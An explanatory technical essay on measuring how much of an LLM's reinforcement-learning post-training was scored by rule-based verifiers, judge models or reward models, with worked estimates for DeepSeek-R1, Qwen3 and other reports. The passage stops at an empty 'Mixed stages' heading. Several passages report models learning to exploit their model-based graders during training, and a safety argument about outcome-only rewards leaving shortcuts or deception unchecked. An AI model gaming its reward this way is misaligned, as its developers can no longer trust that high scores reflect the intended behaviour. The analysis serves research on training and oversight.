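# Measuring the mix of graders across multi-stage post-training

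## Graders, training stages and grader shares

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A shorter period of training, called post-training, then turns it into a usable assistant. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a grader scores them. The grader may be a program that compares a number with an answer key, or another language model that rates the tone of a letter. Developers commonly use several kinds of grader on one model across several stages of training, but they seldom report how much of the training each kind supplied. The grader share is a measure of that amount.

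### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A pretrained model does little besides continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar facts. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token of the response, given everything before it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt tokens. The model learns by imitating these examples, and no grader scores the responses it generates itself.

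In reinforcement learning, the model samples an output for a prompt, a grader turns the output into a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. Each sampled and graded output is called a rollout. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste with a learned judge as the grader, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers teaches judgment with a program as the grader.

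The algorithm behind many of the models discussed below is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model produces a group of rollouts, and the grader gives rollout i a reward r(i). GRPO then computes an advantage:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in rollout i in proportion to A(i). A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, an earlier copy of the model. *GLM-5* (2026), however, removed that penalty from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement.

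Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a slight preference between two adequate replies can affect training as much as the difference between right and wrong. Suppose a verifier gives four rollouts rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are about 1.73 for the correct rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. A reward model that scores four rollouts at 7.2, 6.8, 6.8 and 6.8 produces the same advantages. This partly justifies counting rollouts equally, regardless of grader. But a plain count also includes groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, and these groups have advantages of zero, so they teach the model nothing about which answer is better.

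### Kinds of grader

A verifier is a rule or program that checks an output. For the prompt "Find the sum of the positive divisors of 28 and put the final answer in a box," the program compares the boxed answer with 56 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming task, it runs the submitted code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes both methods, along with option matching for multiple-choice science questions. It also reports leaving mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

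Some questions, such as "Why does ice float on water?", have a right answer that can take too many forms for a simple rule to recognize. For these, developers can prompt a second language model to act as a judge and give it a reference answer. The judge prompt printed in *DeepSeek-R1* contains the question, the reference answer and the response under evaluation, with instructions to analyze the response and then label it correct or incorrect. The instructions also include checking whether the reasoning agrees with the reference, so this kind of judge can evaluate reasoning as well as conclusions.

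A task such as "Write a short note of condolence to a colleague" has no useful reference answer. A judge without a reference works from general instructions or from a rubric, a list of criteria for the response. Under another prompt in *DeepSeek-R1*, the judge must first write its own answer, then compare two candidate responses for helpfulness, relevance and concision. It chooses among five verdicts, which range from one response being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better.

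A reward model scores a reply without instructions or explanation. Given "How can I improve my sleep quality?" and a reply, it returns a single number, such as 2.3. Developers usually build one by replacing the output layer of a language model and training it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred. In the standard formulation, which Lambert sets out, the probability that response a beats response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so only differences between scores are meaningful. A reward model can also learn from labels on individual responses, as DeepSeek's safety model did from responses marked safe or unsafe.

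The model-based graders are judges and reward models. Published reports use these terms inconsistently, so anyone counting graders has to match each report's terms to these categories. In the notation of *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), "verifier" includes judges. Lambert uses "generative reward model" as another name for a judge. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), "model-based reward without reference answer" means a trained reward model, not a prompted judge. The form of the reward doesn't identify the type of grader either, because a judge can return 1 or 0 just as a program does.

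The proportions matter because these graders reward different things and fail in different ways. A program that compares final answers gives full reward to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, and Yang and colleagues point out that tests with gaps can favor unintended behavior. Model-based graders have other weaknesses, which models tend to learn to exploit during training. In the experiments of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against ordinary judges earned ever higher rewards from those judges while their scores from a separate gold-standard judge began to fall. Judges that reasoned before scoring did much better. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of this kind of exploitation. Some safety arguments depend directly on the proportions. If nearly all of a model's reinforcement learning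 rewarded only outcomes, with no check on how the model reached them, then training applied little direct pressure against shortcuts or deception that happened to end in the right answer. That argument is weaker if a large part of the reward came from graders that assess the whole response, although there may then be a worry that the model learned to please its graders.

### The usual order of stages

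A stage is a stretch of training with one objective and one data mix, ending in a saved checkpoint. A common sequence has four stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, which gives the model a readable format and a reasonable starting level. The second is a reasoning stage, which uses reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems, scored largely by verifiers. The third is more supervised fine-tuning on a broader mix, part of which developers produce by rejection sampling, where they generate many outputs and keep only those that a grader accepts. The fourth is a general stage of reinforcement learning, aimed at helpfulness, safety, format and other things users will want. Lambert calls DeepSeek-R1 the clearest documented case and lists the larger Qwen3 models among those that followed it.

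The general stage in these reports mixes rule-based and model-based graders, and models can also grade earlier stages, so "verifiers first, models later" is not an accurate summary. In the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, reasoning prompts keep their rule-based rewards and only the general prompts go to reward models. The general stage in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* combines rules, a judge with reference answers and a reward model trained on human preferences. *GLM-5* lists rule-based functions and two kinds of model-based grader for its general stage, and it had already used judge models in its reasoning stage.

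Other pipelines break the pattern more clearly. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe an eight-stage Amazon recipe that moves broadly from hard checks to softer signals. However, its instruction-following stage uses a rubric judge and runs before two agent stages that rely on rule-based assertions and execution tests. They explain that the order follows how easily the model could game each reward, and they saw no serious gaming of the instruction-following judge. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that ends with reinforcement learning scored entirely by programs, which the developers chose so that noise from a reward model could not dominate the training signal. Some 2026 recipes end with no grader. They train several specialist models and merge them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own outputs and learns to match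 a teacher's token probabilities on them. A stage's position is therefore a poor guide to who or what graded it, so graders have to be counted within each stage.

### Shares within a stage and across stages

The share s(k,g) is the fraction of stage k whose reward came from grader type g. If stage k drew 40% of its rollouts from problems with a verifier and 60% from prompts scored by a reward model, then s(k, verifier) = 0.4 and s(k, reward model) = 0.6. The shares add up to one in any stage that uses graders. Some rollouts have two graders, as when DeepSeek adds a format check to a reward model's score. It is probably best to assign such a rollout to the grader that assesses the substance of the answer, and to state this convention.

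To get one figure for the whole of training, multiply each stage's share by a stage weight w(k) and add:

S(g) = Σ w(k) · s(k,g), summed over all stages k, with Σ w(k) = 1

A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. Verifiers grade all 900 training steps in stage one, and model-based graders supply 60% of the rewards in stage two, which has 100 steps. The combined model-graded share is then w(1) × 0 + w(2) × 0.6.

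| Stage weights | w(1) | w(2) | Model-graded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to steps | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Equal for each stage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Last stage only | 0 | 1 | 60% |

All three rows describe the same training run, and the arithmetic in each is correct. Because the weights add up to one, the combined share always lies between the lowest and highest stage shares. Here it can be anything from 0 to 60%.

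The formula depends on three choices: the unit, the division into stages, and the weights. The unit affects both the share within a stage and any weights based on a stage's size. Suppose each step of stage two used four times as many rollouts as a step of stage one. Weighting by rollouts would then give stage two 400/1,300 of the total weight and raise the model-graded share from 6% to about 18%. Or suppose the verifier-graded rollouts in stage two were five times as long as the others, which is plausible when one prompt asks for a competition proof-style calculation and another for a short email. Counting tokens instead of rollouts would then lower the model-graded share of stage two from 60% to about 23%. Differences this large can occur in real data. In the supervised mix that Chang and colleagues describe, mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 18.8% of the samples but 49.1% of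 the tokens that count towards the loss.

How a run is divided into stages can also change the result. Suppose stage two ran for 40 steps on verifiers alone and then for 60 steps on model-based graders alone, with a checkpoint saved in between. Treated as three stages, the same run has a model-graded share of 33% under equal weights and 100% if only the last stage counts. Weighting by steps still gives 6%, because it divides all the model-graded steps by all the steps, wherever the boundaries fall. Supervised stages have no grader in the strict sense, but a grader may have selected their data, so the choice to include or exclude them needs to be justified.

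Weighting stages by their number of steps gives an early step the same weight as a late one, while counting only the last stage assumes that no effect of the earlier stages remains. The argument for favoring later stages is that they can override earlier ones by reversing a behavior or capability that earlier training produced. Whether they do depends on retention, the fraction of an earlier stage's effect that is still present at the end. In the invented case, if each step had the same initial effect and the stages were weighted by how much of their effect survived, equal weights for the two stages would be right only if about one ninth of stage one's effect remained.

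## Counting grader shares in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published enough detail about R1 to calculate a grader share, which ranges from about 3% to about 45% depending on the unit. R1 went through two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, all the rewards came from verifiers. The second ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general prompts and reward models only for the last 400 because it had found that longer training against a preference reward could lead the model to exploit it. Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, were the only model-based graders in either stage, so the model-graded share of the second stage is the part they scored.

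### Prompts

The simplest count uses the prompts that DeepSeek prepared for reinforcement learning. The table below gives the prompt counts listed in *DeepSeek-R1* and the average length of DeepSeek's supervised examples of each type, which is used later in the token calculation.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Average tokens per supervised example | Main grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 6,094 | Verifier |
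| Code | 17,000 | 7,436 | Verifier |
| Science (multiple choice) | 22,000 | 4,929 | Verifier |
| Logic | 15,000 | 2,739 | Verifier |
| General | 66,000 | 1,420 | Reward model |

General prompts make up 66,000 of the 146,000, or 45%. The text accompanying the list also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 harmlessness prompts, apparently in addition to those listed. Including both gives 78,000 out of 166,000, or 47%. Including only the bug-fixing problems gives 43%, and including only the harmlessness prompts gives 49%, so this uncertainty makes little difference.

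The figure of 66,000 is less certain. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and the list labels the output type for general prompts "ranked responses", which suits preference data better than rollout prompts. DeepSeek may have used the same prompts for both purposes, or the list may mistakenly give the size of the reward model's training set.

A more basic problem with counting prompts is that a prompt never used in training counts as much as one used several times.

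### Steps and rollouts

Reward models contributed to 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, or 23.5%. Their share of the rollouts was at most that high, because the same steps also included reasoning prompts graded by verifiers.

Counting rollouts requires the batch size. In the first stage, each step used 32 questions and sampled 16 outputs for each, making 512 rollouts. DeepSeek reports that the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings and names a lower sampling temperature as the key difference, so it is reasonable to assume the same batch size. Under that assumption, the last 400 steps had 400 × 32 = 12,800 question slots. Even if every slot had gone to a different general prompt, training would have used only 19% of the 66,000 and left 53,200 unused.

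DeepSeek does not give the mix of prompts in those 400 steps. If q is the fraction that were general, the model-graded share of rollouts is:

(400 / 1,700) × q

If DeepSeek sampled prompts in proportion to the listed pool, q is 0.452 and the share is 10.6%, or about 93,000 of the stage's 870,400 rollouts. The batch size cancels out of the percentage as long as it stayed constant. The share is far below 45% because the first 1,300 steps used only reasoning prompts. If no prompt came up twice, the whole stage used about 61% of the reasoning prompts but only 9% of the general ones.

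The figure of 12,800, unlike the percentage, depends on what counts as a step. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the report published in Nature, defines a step as a single update of the model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches, which gives 512 outputs per update and matches the stated batch size. If a step meant a whole round of generation, 400 steps would have 204,800 question slots, enough to go through the general prompts three times, but this would contradict the statement that each step has 32 questions.

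DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a separate model that DeepSeek trained from the same base model with verifiers and no supervised stage, probably trained on a larger set of prompts than the one listed. It ran for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data according to the report. At 32 questions per step, that is 332,800 questions, which implies a pool of 208,000 prompts. The list contains only 80,000 reasoning prompts, or 88,000 with bug-fixing. If R1's second stage also drew on the larger set, general prompts would be 24% of the pool and the model-graded share of rollouts would fall to 5.7%.

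### Tokens

Reasoning rollouts are much longer than replies to general prompts, so the model-graded share is even lower when counted in tokens. DeepSeek does not publish rollout lengths by type of prompt. The lengths of its supervised examples are a plausible substitute, because the second reinforcement learning stage started from a model that had just been fine-tuned on those examples.

Let L(g) be the average length of a general rollout and L(r) that of a reasoning rollout. The model-graded share of tokens is:

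400q × L(g) / [400q × L(g) + (1,700 − 400q) × L(r)]

Weighting the four reasoning types by their prompt counts gives an L(r) of about 5,430 tokens, compared with 1,420 for L(g). With q at 0.452, the share is 3.0%. If the last 400 steps had contained only general prompts, the share would be only about 7%.

The supervised examples probably understate the length of reasoning rollouts. DeepSeek kept only correct answers and removed chains of thought with long paragraphs, while reinforcement learning also includes failed attempts, which can reach the 32,768-token limit. On competition problems from 2024, the finished R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens, compared with 6,094 for the mathematics examples. If every reasoning rollout were 8,793 tokens long, the model-graded share would be 1.9%. General replies may have been longer too, and doubling only their length would raise the share to about 6%.

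| Unit | Model-graded share of the second stage | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Listed prompts | 45% | The 66,000 general prompts are reinforcement learning prompts, and every prompt counts once |
| Steps with any model-based reward | 23.5% | None beyond the reported step counts |
| Rollouts | 11% | Constant batch size, 16 outputs for every prompt, and sampling in proportion to the listed pool |
| Tokens | 3% | The assumptions for rollouts, with supervised examples standing in for rollout lengths |

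The rollout figure best matches the definition of a grader share, since each rollout receives one total reward. The prompt figure counts what DeepSeek prepared, and the step figure measures how long the reward models were in use. Whether tokens are a better guide than rollouts to the effect on the model depends on the implementation. In DeepSeek's published objective, the term for each output contains the probability of the whole output. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, so a longer output contributes more terms to the update. Some versions of GRPO divide by the output's length, which moves the calculation closer to counting rollouts equally.

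### The first stage and the GPU hours

All four figures leave out the first reinforcement learning stage, because DeepSeek does not report how many steps it took. Including it can only lower the model-graded share. Under the same assumptions as before, if the first stage took N steps, the model-graded share of rollouts across both stages is about 181 / (1,700 + N), where 181 is the 400 steps multiplied by q. That share is 5.3% if the first stage was as long as the second, and 1.5% if it was as long as R1-Zero's training. Giving extra weight to late steps would raise the share, since all the model-graded steps come at the end.

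There is also a case for leaving the first stage out of the count. As Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, the next supervised stage started again from the base model, so the first stage affected the final model only through the data it helped to generate.

DeepSeek's GPU hours give a rough estimate of N. The report lists 101,000 hours on H800 chips for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the supervised data and 41,000 for R1. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took about 9.7 GPU hours each. At that rate, 41,000 hours would cover about 4,200 steps. That leaves about 2,500 for R1's first stage and makes the model-graded share of rollouts across both stages about 4%. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because R1-Zero's outputs grew much longer during training and DeepSeek raised their maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200.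 The 41,000 hours may also include supervised fine-tuning.

GPU hours cannot show how much training each grader supplied. DeepSeek doesn't divide R1's total by stage, and within a stage, most of the work is the same whichever grader supplies the reward: one part of the system generates the rollouts, and another computes the loss and updates the model. A third part runs the reward models, but it also runs the reference policy, which every rollout needs for the penalty on drifting from that policy. The rule-based checks don't load a model onto the GPUs, and DeepSeek schedules them to overlap with other work so that they add little time. Dividing the hours by grader would therefore require a rule for allocating the shared computation. Counting only each grader's own computation would give the rule-based checks almost no share of a stage in which they scored most of the rollouts.

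### Groups with equal rewards

The rollout count includes groups with equal rewards, whose advantages are zero. Verifiers that return 1 or 0 produce many such groups. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that all G attempts receive the same reward is:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this formula to measure how much training such groups waste. The chance that all 16 attempts at a problem get the same reward is practically zero at a pass rate of 50%, 19% at 90%, 44% at 95% and 85% at 99%. Very hard problems can also produce equal rewards, because every attempt may be wrong. The paper applies the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates for a small Llama model. The formula predicted that 32% of groups of 16 would have equal rewards, and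 drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 30%.

DeepSeek does not report how many of R1's groups tied, but its test results suggest that many could have tied on easier material. R1-Zero reached 90% to 95% on the easier levels of the MATH benchmark early in training. It also solved 98% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and all the R1 checkpoints did better. At an average pass rate of 95%, at least 44% of groups would tie. This is a minimum because the formula curves upwards, so a mixture of problems ties at least as often as a set of problems that all have the average pass rate. If the model always solves 95% of the problems and never solves the rest, every group ties. However, these are benchmark problems, and DeepSeek's training set included olympiad questions that may have tied less often.

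Scores from a reward model rarely tie, because each is a real number that depends on the exact text. Counting only the groups with unequal rewards therefore raises the model-graded share. If 32% of the verifier-graded groups tied and none of the others did, the model-graded share of second-stage rollouts would rise from 10.6% to 15%. With 44% tied, it would be nearly 18%. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary within the group, measured for a given reward. A developer could replace these guesses by logging that fraction for each grader and multiplying the grader's rollout count by it.

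Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, found the same distortion in training on several reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Tasks differed widely in how often their groups tied, meaning that every answer in the group got the same reward, so each task's proportion of the prompts did not match its proportion of the update. Giving a weak task more weight did not fully solve this if many of its groups tied. Discarding the tied groups and sampling replacements did not solve it either, because the batch then filled up with tasks that tied less often. They had to sample so that each task kept its intended proportion after filtering. Anyone reporting grader shares for a run that filters its groups should therefore state whether they counted before or after filtering.

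If a run penalizes drift from the reference policy, the penalty still acts on tied groups, as *ExTra* (2026) proves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates, so these problems mostly held the model in place. DeepSeek used a small penalty coefficient, 0.001, and replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps, so its effect was probably weak in R1.

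Every untied group has an average squared advantage of 1, whichever grader scored it, so by that measure the groups left after excluding ties count equally. Their updates can still differ in size. Bay and Yearick show that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between the average correct and average incorrect rollout. That standard deviation is 0.5 when 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and 0.24 when 15 are. Their result does not cover continuous scores, so it can't be used to weight groups scored by R1's verifiers against groups scored by its reward models. Because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, much of the update from 16 equally good replies may also be noise, so counting such a group in full could give reward models too much credit.

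### Several rewards on one rollout

The count so far assigns each rollout one grader, but in R1 every rollout had several. On reasoning prompts, DeepSeek added a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. It then added a language-consistency reward, the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, to stop the model from mixing languages. On general prompts, the total was the reward model's score plus the format and language rewards, so a reward model never scored a second-stage rollout alone. The 10.6% figure depends on the convention of assigning each rollout to the grader that assesses the substance of the answer.

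The extra rewards also change what happens when every answer in a group gets the same accuracy reward. Suppose all 16 answers are correct and properly formatted, but one chain of thought has 2% of its words in the wrong language. Its reward is 0.02 lower than the others. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that rollout has an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 have 0.26. One wrong answer among 16 would produce the same advantages, so the group still trains the model at full strength, but only on language.

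*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives the general derivation for a diversity reward added to accuracy. For two rewards with equal weight, the variance within a group is:

Var(total) = Var(first) + Var(second) + 2 × Cov(first, second)

If accuracy does not vary within a group, variance in the second reward can still produce a gradient. This undoes part of the correction for tied groups in R1. The language reward is a simple rule, so a group that ties on accuracy but varies in language is still verifier-graded. The model-graded share of the rollouts that produced a gradient would then be between 11% and 18%, depending on how often language and format varied.

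The same equation can also be used to divide one rollout among its graders. Each grader's share can be the covariance of its reward with the total reward, divided by the variance of the total, so that the shares add up to one. Suppose that 12 of 16 answers are correct, which gives accuracy a variance of 0.1875, and that language consistency has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is unrelated to accuracy. The language reward then accounts for about 1.3% of the variance. If all 16 answers are correct, accuracy does not vary, and the language reward accounts for 100%. On a general prompt, its share depends on the spread of the reward model's scores. It is 0.25% if the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and 20% if they have a standard deviation of 0.1. DeepSeek does not report this spread, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation for R1.

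This sensitivity to scale is a known weakness of adding rewards before normalizing them. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of several rewards accounts for about 91% of the quantity that sets the size of the advantages because its values are more spread out. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that rewards with low variance can have little effect under GRPO for the same reason, and proposes rescaling each reward separately before adding them. With K unrelated rewards, each would then contribute 1/K of the variance. *GDPO* (2026) also normalizes each reward separately, partly because the usual method loses information. For example, a pair of rollouts with total rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with 0 and 2, even though the better rollout in the second pair earned both available rewards. Normalizing rewards before adding them, rather than after, can change a run's grader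 shares even if its prompts, rollouts and graders stay the same.

A reward that accounts for a small part of the variance can still have a large effect on behavior. DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. Adding the reward left math performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. No other reward in that experiment was aimed at language, so a modest but steady signal was enough to control language consistency.

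R1's helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary that the user sees, while its safety reward model also scores the chain of thought. This matters for the argument that training on outcomes puts little direct pressure on how a model reasons. If the 12,000 harmlessness prompts are additional to the listed ones and DeepSeek sampled from all 166,000 in proportion, a model-based grader assessed the content of the reasoning in only about 1.7% of second-stage rollouts, compared with the 11% in which a reward model scored some part of the output.

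## Estimating grader shares in Qwen3 and other reports with missing counts

The published figures for Qwen3 support only a wide range for its grader share, even after a unit is chosen. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of training for the flagship models and distillation for the smaller ones. The four stages were, in order, supervised fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more supervised fine-tuning so that one model could answer with or without a long chain of thought, and general reinforcement learning.

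For the reasoning stage, the team collected 3,995 query-verifier pairs. They chose queries that the first stage had not used, that the model could learn from, that were as hard as possible, and that covered many sub-domains. The 235-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs for 170 steps.

The general stage covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, including following instructions and formats, pleasing users on open-ended questions, calling tools, and answering from retrieved documents. Three kinds of grader supplied the rewards: rules, the older model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scoring responses against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preference data. The Qwen3 Technical Report doesn't give the number of prompts or steps, or the proportion of rewards from each grader.

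### The range for Qwen3

Let T be the number of steps in the general stage and m the fraction of that stage scored by model-based graders. If verifiers scored the whole reasoning stage, and every step had the same number of rollouts, the model-graded share of both stages is:

mT / (170 + T)

Neither T nor m is public, so the values in this table are purely hypothetical.

| General-stage steps (T) | m = 0.3 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.7 |
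|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| 170 | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| 400 | 21% | 35% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 43% | 60% |

The share approaches m as the general stage gets longer. A 10% error in m always changes the share by 10%, but the effect of a 10% error in T shrinks as the stage gets longer, from about 5% when T is 170 to about 1.5% when T is 1,000. If the Qwen Team released only one of the two numbers, m would therefore be more useful, unless the general stage was very short or its length is uncertain by a large factor.

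Either of the formula's two assumptions could also be wrong. The team describes rule-based rewards as "widely used" in the reasoning stage, which is slightly weaker than saying that it used nothing else. If model-based graders scored a fraction a of that stage, the numerator becomes 170a + mT. With a at only 0.1, the lowest figure in the table would rise from 7% to 15%. If each general step had c times as many rollouts as a reasoning step, cT replaces T in the formula. With T at 170 and m at 0.5, the share is 10% if c is one quarter and 40% if c is 4.

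### Steps of different sizes

Step counts alone don't show how long Qwen3's reasoning stage was relative to R1's second stage, because the number of rollouts per step may differ. R1's second stage ran for 1,700 steps of 512 rollouts each. Qwen3's reasoning stage ran for 170 steps, but the Qwen Team says only that a large batch and many rollouts per query helped. At 512 rollouts per step, Qwen3's total would be about 87,000, a tenth of R1's. At 8,192 per step, it would be 1.4 million, which is more than R1's.

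The team also trained off-policy, on outputs sampled from a slightly older version of the model, so here too a "step" could mean either one update or one full round of generation.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, gives a batch size of 8,192 for a reinforcement learning stage of 120 steps. The figure apparently counts rollouts, as NVIDIA's batch sizes for other stages do. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 80 prompts per batch, 16 rollouts per prompt and roughly 100,000 prompts in all, which implies about 1,250 steps. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller set of counts for a model trained for Indian entrance examinations with rule-based rewards alone.

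| Training | Steps | Rollouts per step | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, second stage | 1,700 | 512 | 870,000 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, joint stage | 120 | 8,192 | 983,000 |
| A.X K2, all stages | about 1,250 | 1,280 | 1.6 million |
| Aryabhata 2, all phases | about 6,000 | 128 to 1,024 | 1.0 to 2.0 million |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning stage | 170 | not published | unknown |

The step counts in the first four rows differ by a factor of 50, while the rollout totals differ by little more than a factor of two.

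Steps can also change in size within a run. In the last phase of Aryabhata 2, Rastogi and colleagues increased the rollouts per question from 64 to 128, after using 8 to 16 earlier. That phase had about 12% of the steps and 15% of the questions, but 21% to 51% of the rollouts, depending on when the batch sizes changed. If a reward model had scored that phase, its share would have varied just as much.

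Prompt counts are no better for comparing Qwen3 with R1. DeepSeek listed 80,000 reasoning prompts, 20 times as many as the Qwen Team, but probably did not use them all in R1's second stage. The Qwen Team probably used each of its 3,995 prompts several times. With 128 queries per step, for example, 170 steps would go through the full set more than five times.

### Shared categories

A comparison also needs categories that fit both reports. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) divides R1's rewards into rule-based and model-based. Two categories are enough for R1, but Qwen3 uses a language model to judge responses against reference answers, a task often done with rules. Using four categories allows this judge to be counted separately.

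| Category | R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Answer matching, code tests, format and language rules | All query-verifier pairs in the reasoning stage; rules in the general stage |
| Judge with a reference answer | None in reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the general stage |
| Judge without a reference answer | None in reinforcement learning | None reported |
| Reward model | Helpfulness and safety models | Preference model in the general stage |

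Counting the judge with a reference answer as a verifier instead of a model-based grader leaves R1's model-graded share unchanged but can greatly change Qwen3's. Suppose Qwen3's general stage ran for 50 steps, with 40% of its rollouts scored by rules, 45% by the judge and 15% by the reward model. If the judge counts as a model-based grader, the model-graded share across both stages is 14%, more than three times the rough estimate of 4% for R1. If the judge counts as a verifier, Qwen3's share falls to 3.4%, slightly below R1's.

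The Nemotron 3.5 Super project includes an example of this problem. NVIDIA trained a separate reasoning model, later used as a teacher, on batches of 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive programming. A judge model checked the science and mathematics answers, and tests checked the code. The model-graded share of prompts is therefore 95% or zero, depending on whether the judge counts as a model grader.

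Whether to count a model judge with the verifiers or the reward models depends on the purpose of the count. A judge that only decides whether "one half" matches a reference answer of 0.5 rewards the outcome, as a verifier does, so it belongs with the verifiers in an argument about how much training rewarded outcomes alone. But a judge reads free text, and the wording can cause it to grade wrongly, so it belongs with the reward models in an argument about models learning to exploit other models. Published shares should list judges separately so that readers can group them either way.

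Some references are only examples of a good reply, and a different reply could be just as good. To score A.X K2 on human preference, SK Telecom gave the judge a strong external model's response as a reference, and the judge rated accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. This grader is closer to a judge without a reference, so the second category should include only judges whose reference determines which answers are correct. The Qwen Team does not say whether all of its references meet this condition.

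NVIDIA's generative reward model is also hard to classify. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a Qwen3 reasoning model with reinforcement learning to make its ratings agree with preference labels. The resulting model compares two responses in writing, then rates each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and ranks the pair. Its written comparisons resemble a judge's, but its standards come from preference data, so it is reasonable to count it as a reward model. In either category, it is a model-based grader without a reference answer.

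### Two staged recipes

The Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open in a similar order to Qwen3. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a first phase of reinforcement learning for reasoning and a second for preferences and safety. The first phase used about 200,000 prompts, and Upstage typically sampled 8 to 16 responses for each. If Upstage used each prompt only once, the phase had between 1.6 and 3.2 million rollouts.

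However, verifiers did not supply all the rewards in that reasoning phase. Upstage used a reward model for open-ended reasoning, scored some code for style and efficiency, and included interaction quality in the rewards for simulated tool use. Upstage doesn't give the proportions. The formula for Qwen3, which assumes no model grading in the reasoning stage, would therefore underestimate Solar Open's model-graded share.

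Upstage gives no prompt count for the second phase, which is also hard to count in rollouts because it used direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the preferred one, and a grader can affect this training by deciding which responses form a pair. Suppose Upstage had scored 16 responses to each of 50,000 prompts and kept one pair per prompt. The phase would then contain 800,000 scored responses, but only 100,000 would have entered the update. With 3.2 million rollouts in the first phase, the second would have 20% of the total if all scored responses count, and 3% if only those in the update do. The second phase also reused some reasoning data from the first, so treating it as entirely model-graded would probably be wrong.

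A.X K2 also went through several stages, but each one mixed instruction following, human preference and tool use, and later stages added safety. SK Telecom names the graders for each group:

- Rules check instruction following.
- The judge described above scores human preference.
- Rules check single tool calls, and a judge scores longer tool-use tasks if they first pass a validity check.
- Judges score safety and questions about the model's identity.

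The company does not say how many prompts each group or stage had. It also changed the mixture between stages to target the latest checkpoint's weakest behaviors, so even a full breakdown of one stage would not reveal the mixture in the others.

A tool-use attempt that fails the validity check gets the minimum reward without going to the judge. If 30% of attempts failed, the judge would have scored only 70% of the rollouts in a group that looks entirely model-graded. The judge's share would probably rise as the model learned to make valid calls.

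SK Telecom left mathematics and coding out of the four groups because it considered them less suited to this kind of reinforcement learning. A high model-graded share in A.X K2 could therefore be partly due to the lack of a large reasoning stage scored by verifiers. If judges scored half of its 1.6 million rollouts, adding 1.6 million rollouts of verified mathematics would cut the share from 50% to 25% without removing any model-graded training, so absolute counts should accompany the percentages.

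### Mixed stages

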